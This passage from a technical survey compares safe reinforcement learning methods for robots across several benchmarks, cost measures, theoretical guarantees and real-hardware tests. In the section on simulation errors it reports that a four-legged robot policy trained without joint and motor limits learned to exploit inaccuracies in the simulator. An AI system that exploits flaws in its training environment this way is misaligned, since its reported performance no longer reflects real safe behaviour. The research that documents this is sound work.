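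A ghost therefore slows down as it gets closer. With $v_1=0.5$ per second, it approaches at 2 m/s from 4 m away and at 0.5 m/s from 1 m away. The distance $r_1$ strongly affects the difficulty. If $r_1$ is large enough, the ghost stops before it touches the robot, and standing still is safe. If $r_1$ is very small, the ghost keeps approaching, and a safety method can no longer rely on an emergency stop.

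In tests by Zhao and colleagues, replacing hazards with ghosts raised the cost of unconstrained TRPO for eight of nine robots, although they report an increase for every robot. The point robot's cost fell from 7.5 to 6.8 per episode. The increase was tiny for the walker and the drone, but Arm6's cost more than tripled.

The 72 test suites combine nine robots (the eight new ones and Point), four tasks, and either eight hazards or eight ghosts. Zhao and colleagues ran 45 of them, covering all four tasks with hazards but only Goal with ghosts. They set the cost limit to zero for every safe method, which makes the constraint state-wise.

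### Four measures of a training run

Most papers report some of these measures:

- the return, or average total reward per episode, at the end of training
- the average episode cost at the end of training
- the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps
- the total number of violations during training

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy. These two measures are enough to judge safety after convergence, but they leave out accidents during training. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, multiplying the cost rate by the number of training steps gives the number of unsafe steps.

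The final episode cost and the cost rate can rank two runs in opposite order. Suppose two training runs each last 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Run A has 80 unsafe steps in each of its first 4,000 episodes and 5 in each later episode. Run B has 20 in every episode.

| | Final episode cost | Unsafe steps in training | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 5 | 350,000 | 0.035 |
| Run B | 20 | 200,000 | 0.020 |

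Run A is better if training takes place in a simulator and only the final policy will control a real robot, while Run B is better if the robot learns in the real world.

Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate because it can be used to compare runs of different lengths. They acknowledge that early accidents can have less effect on the cost rate when a run is much longer. If run A continued for another 10,000 episodes at a cost of 5, its cost rate would fall to 0.020, the same as run B's, although it would have had twice as many unsafe steps as run B. The cost rate also does not distinguish a steady policy from one whose cost fluctuates around the same average.

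The same reversal occurs in GUARD's results for Arm3 among eight hazards. The safety layer had a lower final episode cost than TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, 0.48 against 2.14, but about twice the cost rate, 0.0115 against 0.0057. Much of the difference in cost rate probably arises because Zhao and colleagues ran the safety layer without constraints for the first third of training, as a warm-up to collect data. If the cost rate in that phase was the same as plain TRPO's average of 0.0293, the warm-up accounts for about 85% of the safety layer's total cost during training.

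When episodes can end early, episode cost also depends on how long they last. The humanoid trained with SCPO had a low cost rate but a high episode cost because its episodes were long.

None of the four measures shows how violations are spread across episodes. The share of episodes without a violation, which Wagner and colleagues use, gives some idea of this, but measuring it takes many test episodes. If a policy breaks a rule in one episode out of a hundred, ten test episodes have a 90% chance of containing no violations, and 30 have a 74% chance. Ji and colleagues' results come from ten evaluations over several random seeds, which is too few to detect rare failures.

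### Scores relative to an unconstrained agent

Rewards and costs have different scales on different tasks, so benchmark papers divide them by the results of an unconstrained agent before averaging. Ray and colleagues use PPO and count only the cost above the limit $d$:

$$\frac{\max\{0,\ J_C-d\}}{J_C^{\text{PPO}}-d}$$

If the cost limit is 25 and PPO has a cost of 48, a policy with a cost of 30 scores 0.22. Policies with costs of 24 and 0 both score zero, although only the one with a cost of 0 is safe at every step.

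GUARD compares each method with TRPO instead:

$$\text{reward score}=\min\Big\{\frac{\text{return}}{\text{TRPO's return}},\ 1\Big\},\qquad \text{cost score}=\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{TRPO's cost}}$$

The reward score is capped at 1, so it never shows when a safe method earns more than TRPO. When Arm6 had to reach goals among ghosts, CPO's return was 10.0 and TRPO's was 1.0, yet both score 1. The unrolling safety layer, with a return of 0.99, scores 0.97. On a chart of these scores, all three would appear to have done about equally well, even though TRPO had hardly learned the task.

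The cap keeps CPO's score of 10 from dominating an average over nine robots. Each result is the mean of only two training runs, so one lucky run could have produced most of that score. Zhao and colleagues also publish the raw returns, which avoids both problems.

Negative returns cause more trouble. Zhao and colleagues first shift all the returns in an experiment so that the lowest is about zero, which makes each method's score depend on the worst method's return. When Arm3 had to push a ball among hazards, TRPO's return was 0.04 and the Lagrangian method's was −195. The Lagrangian method scores about 0.54 because interior-point optimization did even worse, at −420. If interior-point optimization had been left out, the Lagrangian method would have scored about zero.

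The cost score can also mislead when TRPO is already fairly safe. On the drone's Defense task, PCPO had a cost of 0.34 per episode but scored 4.4, because TRPO's cost was only 0.08. On the point robot's Goal task with hazards, the unrolling safety layer had a cost of 7.0 and scored 0.94. The drone result therefore adds nearly five times as much to an average over robots, even though its cost was much lower.

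### How well the tasks measure state-wise safety

The cost signal is suitable for state-wise constraints because the environment returns it at every step. Researchers can set the limit to zero, as Zhao and colleagues did, and count the episodes without violations. Experimenters, rather than the environment, set the usual cumulative limit of 25.

A more serious problem is that the hazards do no harm. Entering one only worsens the robot's safety score, and the robot may gain reward by taking a shorter route through it. The robot also collects a training example at every step inside the hazard, whereas a real robot that drove down a staircase would provide one example before needing repairs. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, in which any violation leads to a failure state that the agent cannot leave and that carries a heavy penalty. A benchmark could approximate this by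 ending the episode at the first violation, so that the robot would lose all the reward it could still have earned.

The legged robots are also designed to avoid falling, the most obvious danger of walking. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that it should stay upright even when its actions are random, and GUARD's walker has its torso at a fixed height. These tasks therefore test whether a policy can steer a complicated body around obstacles, but do little to test whether it can keep its balance. The tests of LOCU on Cassie addressed balance more directly, with limits on tilt and height.

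The way actions are scaled may also favour some families of methods over others. Ray and colleagues set the scales partly by hand, and they warn that filters which move an action to the nearest safe one can be sensitive to this scaling. If one motor's full range moves the robot much farther than another's, the "nearest" safe action may change the robot's movement a lot. A filter's poor score could therefore reflect the scaling as well as the method.

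Of these tasks, GUARD's ghost and pillar tasks with a cost limit of zero come closest to real state-wise safety. Ghosts make the robot plan ahead, and pillars physically stop it. However, Ji and colleagues caution that results from simulated tasks like theirs may not transfer to complex real-world applications.

### Recent papers and faster simulators

Safety-Gymnasium is still in regular use. The SB-TRPO (2025) and UCP (2026) papers both test their methods on it, and the C3PO (2025) and SGPC (2026) papers use the same mix of speed-limit and navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. This makes new methods easier to compare with old ones, but it also keeps the cumulative limit in use. In their April 2026 survey, Kushwaha and colleagues still describe a limit on expected total cost as a popular choice.

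SPARK, the 2025 humanoid benchmark from Changliu Liu's group, is more relevant to robots that work in tight spaces. However, it evaluates safety filters, so its results cannot be compared with those of policies trained on Safety-Gymnasium.

Training time limits all these comparisons in practice. Training one policy in GUARD took about seven hours on most robots and 60 hours on the ant and the walker. At those speeds, running eight methods twice on each of the 45 suites takes roughly 13,500 hours, or a year and a half on a single server. That helps explain why each published number averages only two runs.

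Simulators that run many copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor can shorten training considerably. Ji and colleagues use one for tasks in which two robotic hands throw and catch a ball while keeping their finger joints within safe angles. For locomotion, Lim and Yoo's parallel version of LOCU trained on a simpler task in just over ten minutes, while one GUARD run takes seven hours.

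## What the comparisons between families found

Most papers that introduce a method report that it beats its competitors. Studies that ran several families on the same tasks with the same code provide better evidence of which family offers the best tradeoff between safety and reward. The results of the first large study of this kind, from 2019, were unfavorable to CPO, although CPO's lead author, Joshua Achiam, was a coauthor.

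### Safety Gym: multipliers against CPO

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks: PPO and TRPO without constraints, PPO and TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the three constrained methods had a cost limit of 25 per episode. Training lasted 10 million steps for the point robot and the car and 100 million for Doggo, with three runs per task.

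The table gives each method's final reward, then its excess cost over the limit, both as multiples of plain PPO's.

| Tasks | TRPO | TRPO with multiplier | PPO with multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 1.44 / 0.98 | 0.57 / 0.01 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 1.01 / 0.35 |
| Car | 1.16 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.02 | 0.37 / 0.00 | 0.79 / 0.36 |
| Doggo (four legs) | 0.69 / 1.51 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.55 / 1.07 |
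| All 18 | 1.09 / 1.13 | 0.33 / 0.02 | 0.24 / 0.03 | 0.78 / 0.59 |

Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the limit above any agent that doesn't, which puts the multiplier methods clearly ahead. Their advantage is less clear if reward also counts. On the point robot's tasks, CPO earned 30% less reward than TRPO and removed 64% of TRPO's excess cost. Adding a multiplier to TRPO removed 99% of the excess cost but reduced reward by 61%.

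Neither approach worked on Doggo. The multiplier methods met or nearly met the cost limit but reached at most 5% of PPO's reward, while CPO had a higher excess cost than PPO, which ignores cost. Doggo could walk to its goals when it trained without constraints, so the difficulty was learning to walk and stay safe at the same time.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's constraint violations to approximation errors and infer that their tasks were harder than those in the original CPO experiments. Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations, but they probably recover from errors better. For example, if CPO consistently underestimates the cost of the next policy by 5, it settles about 5 above the limit, because it computes its weight on the cost from scratch at every update and repeats the mistake. A Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier using the cost the agent actually incurred, so the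 multiplier keeps rising until that cost is down to the limit.

Several points count in CPO's favour. Ray and colleagues left out the learned failure predictor, which had removed almost all of CPO's excess cost in the original experiments. They also tuned each class of algorithm by hand, and warn that their results don't show the best each could do. CPO came much closer to the limit in later runs, usually ending within a few units of it in the 2025 tests of C3PO. On the car task in *Saute RL*, CPO and TRPO with a multiplier earned the same reward, with mean costs of 16.75 and 16.65 respectively.

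Achiam himself switched to multipliers. The following year he worked with Stooke and colleagues on the PID method, and they reported a new best result with it on Safety Gym.

### GUARD: eight algorithms and a limit of zero

GUARD adds filters to the comparison and sets the cost limit to zero. Zhao and colleagues built all seven safe methods on the same TRPO code, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Both filters, the safety layer and the unrolling safety layer, had an unconstrained warm-up for the first third of training.

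The table gives final reward and cost per episode when the robot has to reach goals among eight obstacles. The last column gives each method's reward and cost as a fraction of TRPO's, averaged over all nine robots, with stationary hazards.

| Method | Point, hazards | Point, ghosts | Ant, hazards | Ant, ghosts | Nine robots, hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 26.2 / 7.5 | 26.0 / 6.8 | 59.4 / 8.0 | 59.7 / 10.4 | 100% / 100% |
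| One multiplier | 25.5 / 2.5 | 26.3 / 2.1 | 35.0 / 2.8 | 28.6 / 3.0 | 61% / 49% |
| Multiplier for each state (FAC) | 27.0 / 2.2 | 25.9 / 2.6 | 48.3 / 5.7 | 44.2 / 5.7 | 78% / 60% |
| Interior-point (IPO) | 20.3 / 4.4 | 20.2 / 4.1 | 2.6 / 6.3 | 3.0 / 8.1 | 30% / 70% |
| CPO | 25.9 / 3.2 | 26.5 / 2.6 | 60.2 / 8.1 | 56.3 / 9.9 | 93% / 81% |
| PCPO | 24.9 / 3.7 | 26.0 / 3.9 | 60.4 / 8.9 | 58.5 / 9.8 | 81% / 77% |
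| Safety layer | 19.1 / 3.5 | 16.7 / 4.1 | 24.1 / 46.0 | 30.7 / 41.2 | 55% / 127% |
| Unrolling safety layer | 24.7 / 7.0 | 22.2 / 5.9 | 59.2 / 9.2 | 61.3 / 8.9 | 90% / 88% |

For the point robot, a multiplier or CPO removed more than half of the cost with almost no loss of reward. For the ant, CPO and PCPO kept all the reward among still hazards but were no safer than TRPO. Only the single multiplier cut the ant's cost by more than half, but it also reduced the reward by 41% among hazards and 52% among ghosts.

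In GUARD's 45 published experiments, the single multiplier had the lowest final cost in 26, FAC in nine, the safety layer in four, interior-point optimization in three, and CPO or PCPO in the other three. The multiplier's lead was larger with moving hazards, called ghosts, where it had the lowest cost for seven of the nine robots, compared with three of nine with still hazards.

Nearly every method still had violations. The safety layer had the only final cost that rounded to zero, on the drone's Defense task, where it also had the lowest reward of all eight methods.

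In the last column, CPO, FAC and the single multiplier appear to follow a similar trade-off between reward and cost, and to differ mostly in how far they take it. CPO gives up 7% of the reward to remove 19% of the cost, FAC gives up 22% to remove 40%, and the single multiplier gives up 39% to remove 51%. Later reductions in cost sacrifice more reward than the first ones. A lower cost therefore doesn't prove a method is better, because another method might match it with settings that put more weight on safety.

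Interior-point optimization did badly on both measures, but the test was unfair. Its logarithmic penalty requires the cost to be below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero. GUARD's version must have replaced the penalty with something else, so its results are weak evidence about the method as Liu, Ding and Liu designed it.

### Where filters came first and where they came last

Zhao and colleagues contradict themselves about filters. In their summary of the overall results, they write that filters reduce cost better than CPO, PCPO and Lagrangian methods, though sometimes with lower reward. When they later compare the three families, they rank Lagrangian methods first for safety, trust-region methods second and filters last.

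The first statement holds for the safety layer on two robots, the drone and Arm3. On the drone, the safety layer had the lowest or second-lowest cost in all five experiments. On Arm3 with still hazards, its cost was 0.5, compared with 2.1 for the single multiplier and 22.1 for CPO, but its reward was only 21% of TRPO's. On Arm3 with ghosts, its cost was 10.8, higher than the multiplier's 7.5.

The ranking that puts filters last is right for legged robots. The safety layer had a higher cost than unconstrained TRPO for the ant, walker, humanoid and hopper, with both still and moving hazards. The unrolling safety layer never raised the cost as much, but it rarely lowered it much either, and it didn't have the lowest cost in any of the 45 experiments.

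The later ranking uses four experiments, chosen to cover simple and complex robots and easy and hard constraints, and averages the results of the two filters, the safety layer and the unrolling safety layer. For the ant robot among hazards, their average cost is about 28, although the unrolling safety layer's cost was only 9. The whole family's rank therefore depends largely on a single bad result from the safety layer.

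### Variations within each family

GUARD's shared code also allows comparisons between closely related methods. The clearest is between the safety layer, which uses a linear cost model, and the unrolling safety layer, which replaces that model with a learned critic and a step-by-step search. On the drone among still hazards, the safety layer had a cost of 0.2, compared with 1.1 for the unrolling version. On Arm3, the costs were 0.5 and 8.7. The safety layer earned less reward on both tasks, however, and on the ant its cost was higher, at 46.0 compared with 9.2.

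Zhao and colleagues explain that the ant's cost depends on its actions in a strongly nonlinear way, so a linear model is inaccurate. This would also explain why the ant was safer without the layer, because if the estimated slope has the wrong sign, each correction pushes the robot toward the hazard. The ant's cost rate is consistent with this explanation. If the unconstrained first third of training had the same cost rate as plain TRPO, the remaining two thirds had about five times that rate.

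FAC, which uses a multiplier for each state, usually raised both the reward and the cost compared with using a single multiplier. Among still hazards, the walker's reward rose from 33.8 to 42.6 and its cost from 3.4 to 4.4. The point robot did slightly better on both measures with FAC. Zhao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each type of multiplier separately, so some of the difference may come from these settings.

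PCPO's projection step had no consistent effect. On the drone among still hazards, it lowered CPO's cost from 1.0 to 0.2 but also lowered the reward from 18.4 to 5.0. On Arm6, it lowered the reward from 4.4 to 1.2 and slightly raised the cost. On Arm3 among ghosts, it improved both, raising the reward from 115 to 126 and lowering the cost from 15.2 to 10.2.

### Larger studies on Safety-Gymnasium tasks

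Most later comparisons use tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, and many take their algorithms from OmniSafe, a code library that implements dozens of safe methods. Shared code makes these studies easier to compare, but results still depend on the settings. According to OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods*, results are sensitive to the Lagrange multiplier's initial value and learning rate.

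Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the cost limit matters. They did 2,480 training runs on eight tasks, with ten runs for each setting. They first trained policies with 25 fixed weights on the cost, from 0.1 to 10, to find how much reward the agent could earn at each level of cost. They then compared the ordinary multiplier update with PID control at two cost limits per task.

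Whether the ordinary update or PID did better depended on the limit. With a limit of 10, the ordinary update met it on all four navigation tasks and PID on only one. With a limit of 25, PID met it on three and the ordinary update on one, although the ordinary update missed the others by less than 2. When the point robot had to reach goals, the ordinary update's reward fell from 22.8 to 6.6 as the limit tightened from 25 to 10. A ranking at the usual limit of 25 may therefore not hold at a limit of zero.

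CPO's results at a cost limit of zero support this concern. Wagner and colleagues found that it had a lower cost than PPO with a multiplier on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but also a lower reward, which reverses the order from 2019. Their results are also hard to reconcile with GUARD's. In GUARD, CPO's reward was 99% of TRPO's when the point robot had to reach goals, but it was negative on a similar task in Wagner and colleagues' tests. The tasks are not identical, and the two implementations of CPO may handle recovery steps differently.

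Results for multiplier methods are no more consistent. These methods met the limit in the Safety Gym study, but *SteinGate* (2026) reports that PPO and TRPO with multipliers stayed above the limit throughout, and that CPO stayed close to it or above it. When the limit is zero, a multiplier can only rise, so the result also depends on how fast it rises and how long training lasts.

### CRAX: more training runs and no clear winner

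*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology, reports the largest recent comparison and introduces a benchmark that runs thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. The researchers trained seven safe methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of 500 million steps each and a cost limit of 25. In the table, a "win" is the highest reward among the methods that met the limit.

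| Method | How it treats cost | Wins out of 24 | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Penalty that grows while the agent exceeds the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Trust region, with simpler calculations than CPO | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPO with multiplier | Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO with PID | Lagrange multiplier with PID control | 1 | 79% |
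| PPO minus cost | Subtracts the cost from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 25% |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 12% |

As in 2019, the ordinary multiplier was the safest method but rarely earned the most reward. FOCOPS, a trust-region method, stayed within the limit on 83% of tasks and won three times as often, so CPO's poor result in 2019 doesn't apply to all trust-region methods. FOCOPS did best on navigation and worst on tasks where the robot has to walk forward, such as one where a humanoid must crouch under a low ceiling.

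Subtracting the cost from the reward kept PPO within the limit on 88% of the easiest tasks but only 25% of the hardest. This suggests that easy benchmarks can hide the advantage of more elaborate methods.

Tomilin and colleagues also show that such rankings can change with a setting that has nothing to do with safety. In a task where the robot had to push a block, they lowered PPO's limit on how far each update may change the policy. The rewards of P3O and both multiplier methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS. Few papers tune the general settings of their baselines this carefully. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its baselines' settings from earlier publications, and *ProSh* (2025) uses OmniSafe's defaults.

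The number of training runs also affects how reliable the comparisons are. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on the easiest tasks and calculated how uncertain the average would be with fewer runs. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. GUARD used two runs and the Safety Gym study used three. Their averages over many tasks are more reliable than these figures suggest, but a 20% difference on a single GUARD task is very weak evidence. The ant's sixfold increase in cost with the safety layer is harder to dismiss, particularly since a similar increase occurred in the tests with ghosts.

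### Filters with a model are mostly missing

The Safety Gym study and CRAX include no filters, and the two filters in GUARD both learn their cost models from data. GUARD's findings on filters therefore don't apply to those that know the dynamics or can query a simulator. ISSA, one such filter, had no violations in its own Safety Gym tests.

Shields also did well, on much smaller problems. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a shielded PPO agent with CPO and with PPO using a multiplier, at a cost limit of 0.5. On the two simplest tasks, CPO found the best policy within roughly that limit but learned much more slowly than the shielded agent, and the multiplier method did not converge. On four harder tasks, neither competitor converged within a million steps. These comparisons favour filters, but the filters had information that their competitors lacked,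 so the results reflect the value of having a model as well as the merits of filters.

### Who ran the test

The ISSA and shielding results come from tests by the methods' own developers, as do the results in *SB-TRPO* and *SteinGate*. *CSPO* compares its method with eleven others from several families, an unusually broad set, but the method's developers also chose its settings. The Safety Gym study, GUARD, CRAX and the study by Spoor and colleagues are more neutral because none of them entered a new method in the comparison.

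Sauté RL's safety results varied widely between papers. In its original paper, it was far safer than CPO on the car task. In the tests for *ProSh*, a version built on PPO was usually the only competing method that stayed safe during training. But *SteinGate* reports that a PPO-based version frequently exceeded the limit, and in CRAX, Sauté met the limit on only a quarter of the tasks.

Almost all these studies also judge safety by average cost, which can hide rare failures. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a stricter test to its own method and seven competitors. It counts an episode as safe only if every state satisfies every constraint, and it reports the largest violation. Each method gets ten training runs and 10,000 test episodes, enough to detect a failure rate of one in a thousand. The 128 episodes in each CRAX evaluation would usually miss failures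 that rare.

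## What must be known before safety can be guaranteed

A safety guarantee that covers training has to hold before the robot has produced any data, so it must be based on something known in advance. Test episodes can show that a finished policy rarely fails, but they take place after training.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a robot stands in front of a floor panel it has never stepped on. In world A the panel is solid, while in world B it gives way, and the robot falls through and breaks. The two worlds are otherwise identical, so the robot cannot tell which one it is in before it steps on the panel.

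Let $p$ be the probability that the robot ever steps on the panel in world A while learning. Until it does, its observations have the same distribution in both worlds, so it also steps on the panel with probability $p$ in world B, where the panel breaks. A learning algorithm that guarantees safety in both worlds must therefore have $p=0$, which means the robot never crosses the panel in world A, even if its goal is on the other side. Relaxing the guarantee to 99% probability hardly helps, because the robot can then cross in at most 1% of training runs.

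This robot can stay safe by standing still. If a robot doesn't know of any safe action, no algorithm can guarantee its safety. Suppose it has ten possible first actions and could be in any of ten worlds, each with a different fatal action. It has to act before it can tell which world it is in. The probabilities of the ten actions add up to 1, so at least one action has a probability of 10% or more, and that action is fatal in one of the worlds.

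*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Dalal and colleagues apply the same reasoning to state-wise constraints. They add that penalties in the reward do not help, because the agent must violate the constraints many times before the penalties change its behaviour.

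### What breaks the argument

The argument concerns guarantees that hold in every conceivable world, so it no longer applies once we know enough to rule out world B. That knowledge can come from an engineer's model showing that the panel will carry the robot's weight, or from a simulator in which a copy of the robot tries the panel.

A simulator used to train a safe policy must model the dangers accurately, though other parts of it can be inaccurate. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a policy in a simulator that contains the dangers but not the task, then use it to collect the first data in the real task. They prove that a policy that stays within the cost limit in the simulator also does so in reality if every action has the same expected future cost in both. Their limit applies to the total cost of an episode, so it allows some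 unsafe steps.

If the safety margin changes smoothly across the floor, the robot can learn about the panel by measuring the floor around it. Suppose the margin changes by at most 2 per metre and the robot has measured a margin of 0.5. Every point within 0.25 m is then safe, and measurements there can certify points further out. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) uses similarity in this way to extend what an agent has learned from safe actions to untried ones. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that an agent can safely keep collecting data where it is most uncertain and learn the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time. But someone has to supply the smoothness bound, and if the margin can in fact change by 10 per metre, it could reach zero within 5 cm.

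A robot that starts with a safe policy can follow it while it learns. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) compares two agents with a limit on expected total cost. The first knows a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the limit, and can learn with no violations, with high probability. The gap between that policy's cost and the limit leaves room to explore. The second knows only that such a policy exists, and can keep its violations bounded but not at zero. The result doesn't apply to a limit of zero when costs are never negative, because no policy can then have a cost below the limit.

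Past data help if they include an accident with this panel or a similar one, which often requires another robot to have already had that accident. Recovery RL, for example, learned from deliberate collisions.

Plaut and colleagues replace prior knowledge with a mentor, whom the agent asks for help in unfamiliar states. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests become rarer, even if some mistakes are irreversible. The guarantee still requires a form of smoothness, because the agent must apply the mentor's advice to similar states. After $T$ steps in a state space with $n$ dimensions, the bound on the agent's average shortfall is roughly proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps in two dimensions, but about $2\times10^{22}$ times as many in 36, the size of a four-legged robot's state.

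Even with the right knowledge, finding the best safe policy may be impractical. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) shows that optimising over all policies guaranteed to be safe is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Its method therefore searches a smaller set of safe policies and may miss the best one.

### What each family promises

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues conclude that every theoretical guarantee depends on prior knowledge or an assumption about the dynamics, and that weaker assumptions give weaker guarantees. The table compares the families of methods by their assumptions and guarantees.

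| Family | Promise | When it holds | What it assumes | How this fails on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier functions and reachability | Certain safety | During and after training | Known dynamics, bounded disturbances, a valid safe set | The robot carries a load, its motors respond late, or a gust exceeds the bound |
| Shields | Certain safety, or limited risk with a probabilistic shield | During and after training | A finite model that covers everything the environment can do | Something happens that the model excludes |
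| Safe set algorithm with a simulator (ISSA) | Certain safety | During and after training | An exact simulator and simple geometry | Friction and contact differ from the simulator's |
| Gaussian-process methods | Safety with high probability | During and after training | A known smoothness bound, plus a safe start or data from the whole state space | A foot hits the ground abruptly, or wear makes old data wrong |
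| Safety layers and safety critics | Nothing useful for single steps | – | Accurate cost estimates | The robot meets a danger unlike those in its data |
| Lagrange multipliers | Expected total cost within the limit | After convergence | Slow multiplier updates and long training in the right environment | The robot moves differently from the simulator |
| Trust region, total cost (CPO) | Expected total cost not far above the limit, though the bound is very loose | After each update | A current policy within the limit, accurate estimates | Small samples miss rare accidents |
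| Trust region, highest cost (SCPO, ASCPO) | Expected highest cost within the limit; for ASCPO, a minimum probability of this | After each update | Accurate estimates; for ASCPO, a variance that is never small | Small samples miss the worst episodes |

All of the strong guarantees depend on knowledge or access that is hard to obtain. Zhao and colleagues say that exact equations are rarely available outside controlled settings, that access to the target system can be costly or risky, and that smoothness is hard to verify. They consider learned dynamics the most promising way to relax these assumptions, provided the algorithm can detect and correct errors in its model.

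### From the simulator to the robot

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from simulators, so its value depends on how closely simulated robots behave like real ones. Three recent studies measured safety both in simulation and on real robots.

*Safe Execution of RL Policies* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) adds a barrier filter to the walking policy of a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. The policy had already learned under constraints on joint position, torque and ankle collisions. The filter also limits joint speed and other collisions between parts of the body. One version of the filter stays as close as possible to the policy's torques, and another to the accelerations those torques would produce.

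In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) had a Unitree G1 humanoid walk past a bin. Learned reachability filters used a camera, a laser scanner (LiDAR) or both to determine when to replace the robot's speed and turning commands. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) tested policies that imitated an expert instead of learning from reward, using a small Crazyflie drone among obstacles.

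| Robot and controller | Measure | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, constrained policy alone | Violations per second | 3.14 | 10.04 |
| H1, with filter (torque version) | Violations per second | 0 | 0.80 |
| H1, with filter (acceleration version) | Violations per second | 0 | 1.32 |
| G1, no filter | Runs with a collision | 49% | 100% |
| G1, camera filter | Runs with a collision | 30% | 80% |
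| G1, laser filter | Runs with a collision | 20% | 30% |
| G1, filter with both sensors | Runs with a collision | 18% | 20% |
| Crazyflie, imitation policy | Unsafe runs | 59% | 75% |

Safety was worse on the robot in every case. On the H1, the filter still removed about 90% of the violations, including all the torque violations, which made up most of the total. The remaining violations were all of joint speed, and the acceleration version of the filter produced more of these than using no filter, 1.32 per second against 1.05. The robot's mass in the manufacturer's model was off by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of its weight, and Muraccioli and colleagues could only partly correct this.

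Their theory explains why the filter lost some of its effect instead of failing completely. If unmodelled forces change a joint's acceleration by at most $\bar\delta$, and the filter lets the joint approach its speed limit at a rate set by $\lambda$, a joint that starts within the limit can exceed it by at most $\bar\delta/\lambda$. With $\bar\delta=10$ rad/s² and $\lambda=20$ per second, the excess is at most 0.5 rad/s. A better model or a larger $\lambda$ lowers this bound. But the bound holds only if the filter can always find an allowed action, and $\bar\delta$ could be large when a foot hits the ground.

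Muraccioli and colleagues also tested the filter on a Kinova robot arm, which has no foot impacts and accepts torque commands directly. The filter prevented every violation on the arm, while the unfiltered policy exceeded a joint limit and triggered a safety shutdown.

The G1 comparison is less reliable, because the bin blocked the robot's path in every real run but not in every simulated one. After Li fine-tuned the filters on 157 recordings from the real robot, collisions fell to 50% of runs with the camera and 10% with the laser scanner, whether alone or combined with the camera. Each filter had only ten runs, so 10% means a single collision, and the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

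To trace the cause of a real collision, researchers in the drone study restarted the imitation policy in simulation from just before the impact, and it avoided the obstacle. The failure therefore came from differences between the simulator and the real drone. A policy trained to be safe under disturbances was about as safe in reality as in simulation.

Other tests link violations to model errors. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) had a G1 make a fast chopping motion above a table. A filter on the motor commands kept the hand off the table in simulation but allowed small violations on the robot. The study lists delays, sensor noise and model errors as the main differences between simulation and hardware, and recommends a second filter on the planned motion. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a real drone's barrier function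 dipped slightly below zero, but the drone still met all its original constraints because the barrier was stricter than those constraints. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports no unintended contact in simulation or on hardware as long as the filter's map of the equipment matched the scene.

Training can also make a simulator's errors matter more, because a simulator that is accurate for ordinary walking may still be wrong about the unusual movements that earn the most reward. In *LoComposition* (2026), a policy trained to control a four-legged robot without joint and motor limits learned to exploit inaccuracies in the simulator. Adding these limits as constraints cut violations by over 99%, and the constrained policy walked on a real robot without retraining.

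#### Allowing for the gap in advance

Engineers often train on many versions of the simulator, with different masses and frictions, in the hope that the real robot falls somewhere among them. In tests by As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, policies trained in this way met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on a real race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The real cost has the upper bound

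$$C_{\text{real}}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[C_{\text{sim}}]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[D]$$

where $D$ is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, and $L$ limits how fast the expected future cost can change with the state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L=1$, an average distance of 0.01 can add 0.99 to the cost.

Measuring $D$ requires the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it from how much the simulators disagree about the next state. During training, it adds a multiple of this disagreement to the cost. With this penalty, both robots stayed within the limit on average, over ten trials for the Go1 and five for the car.

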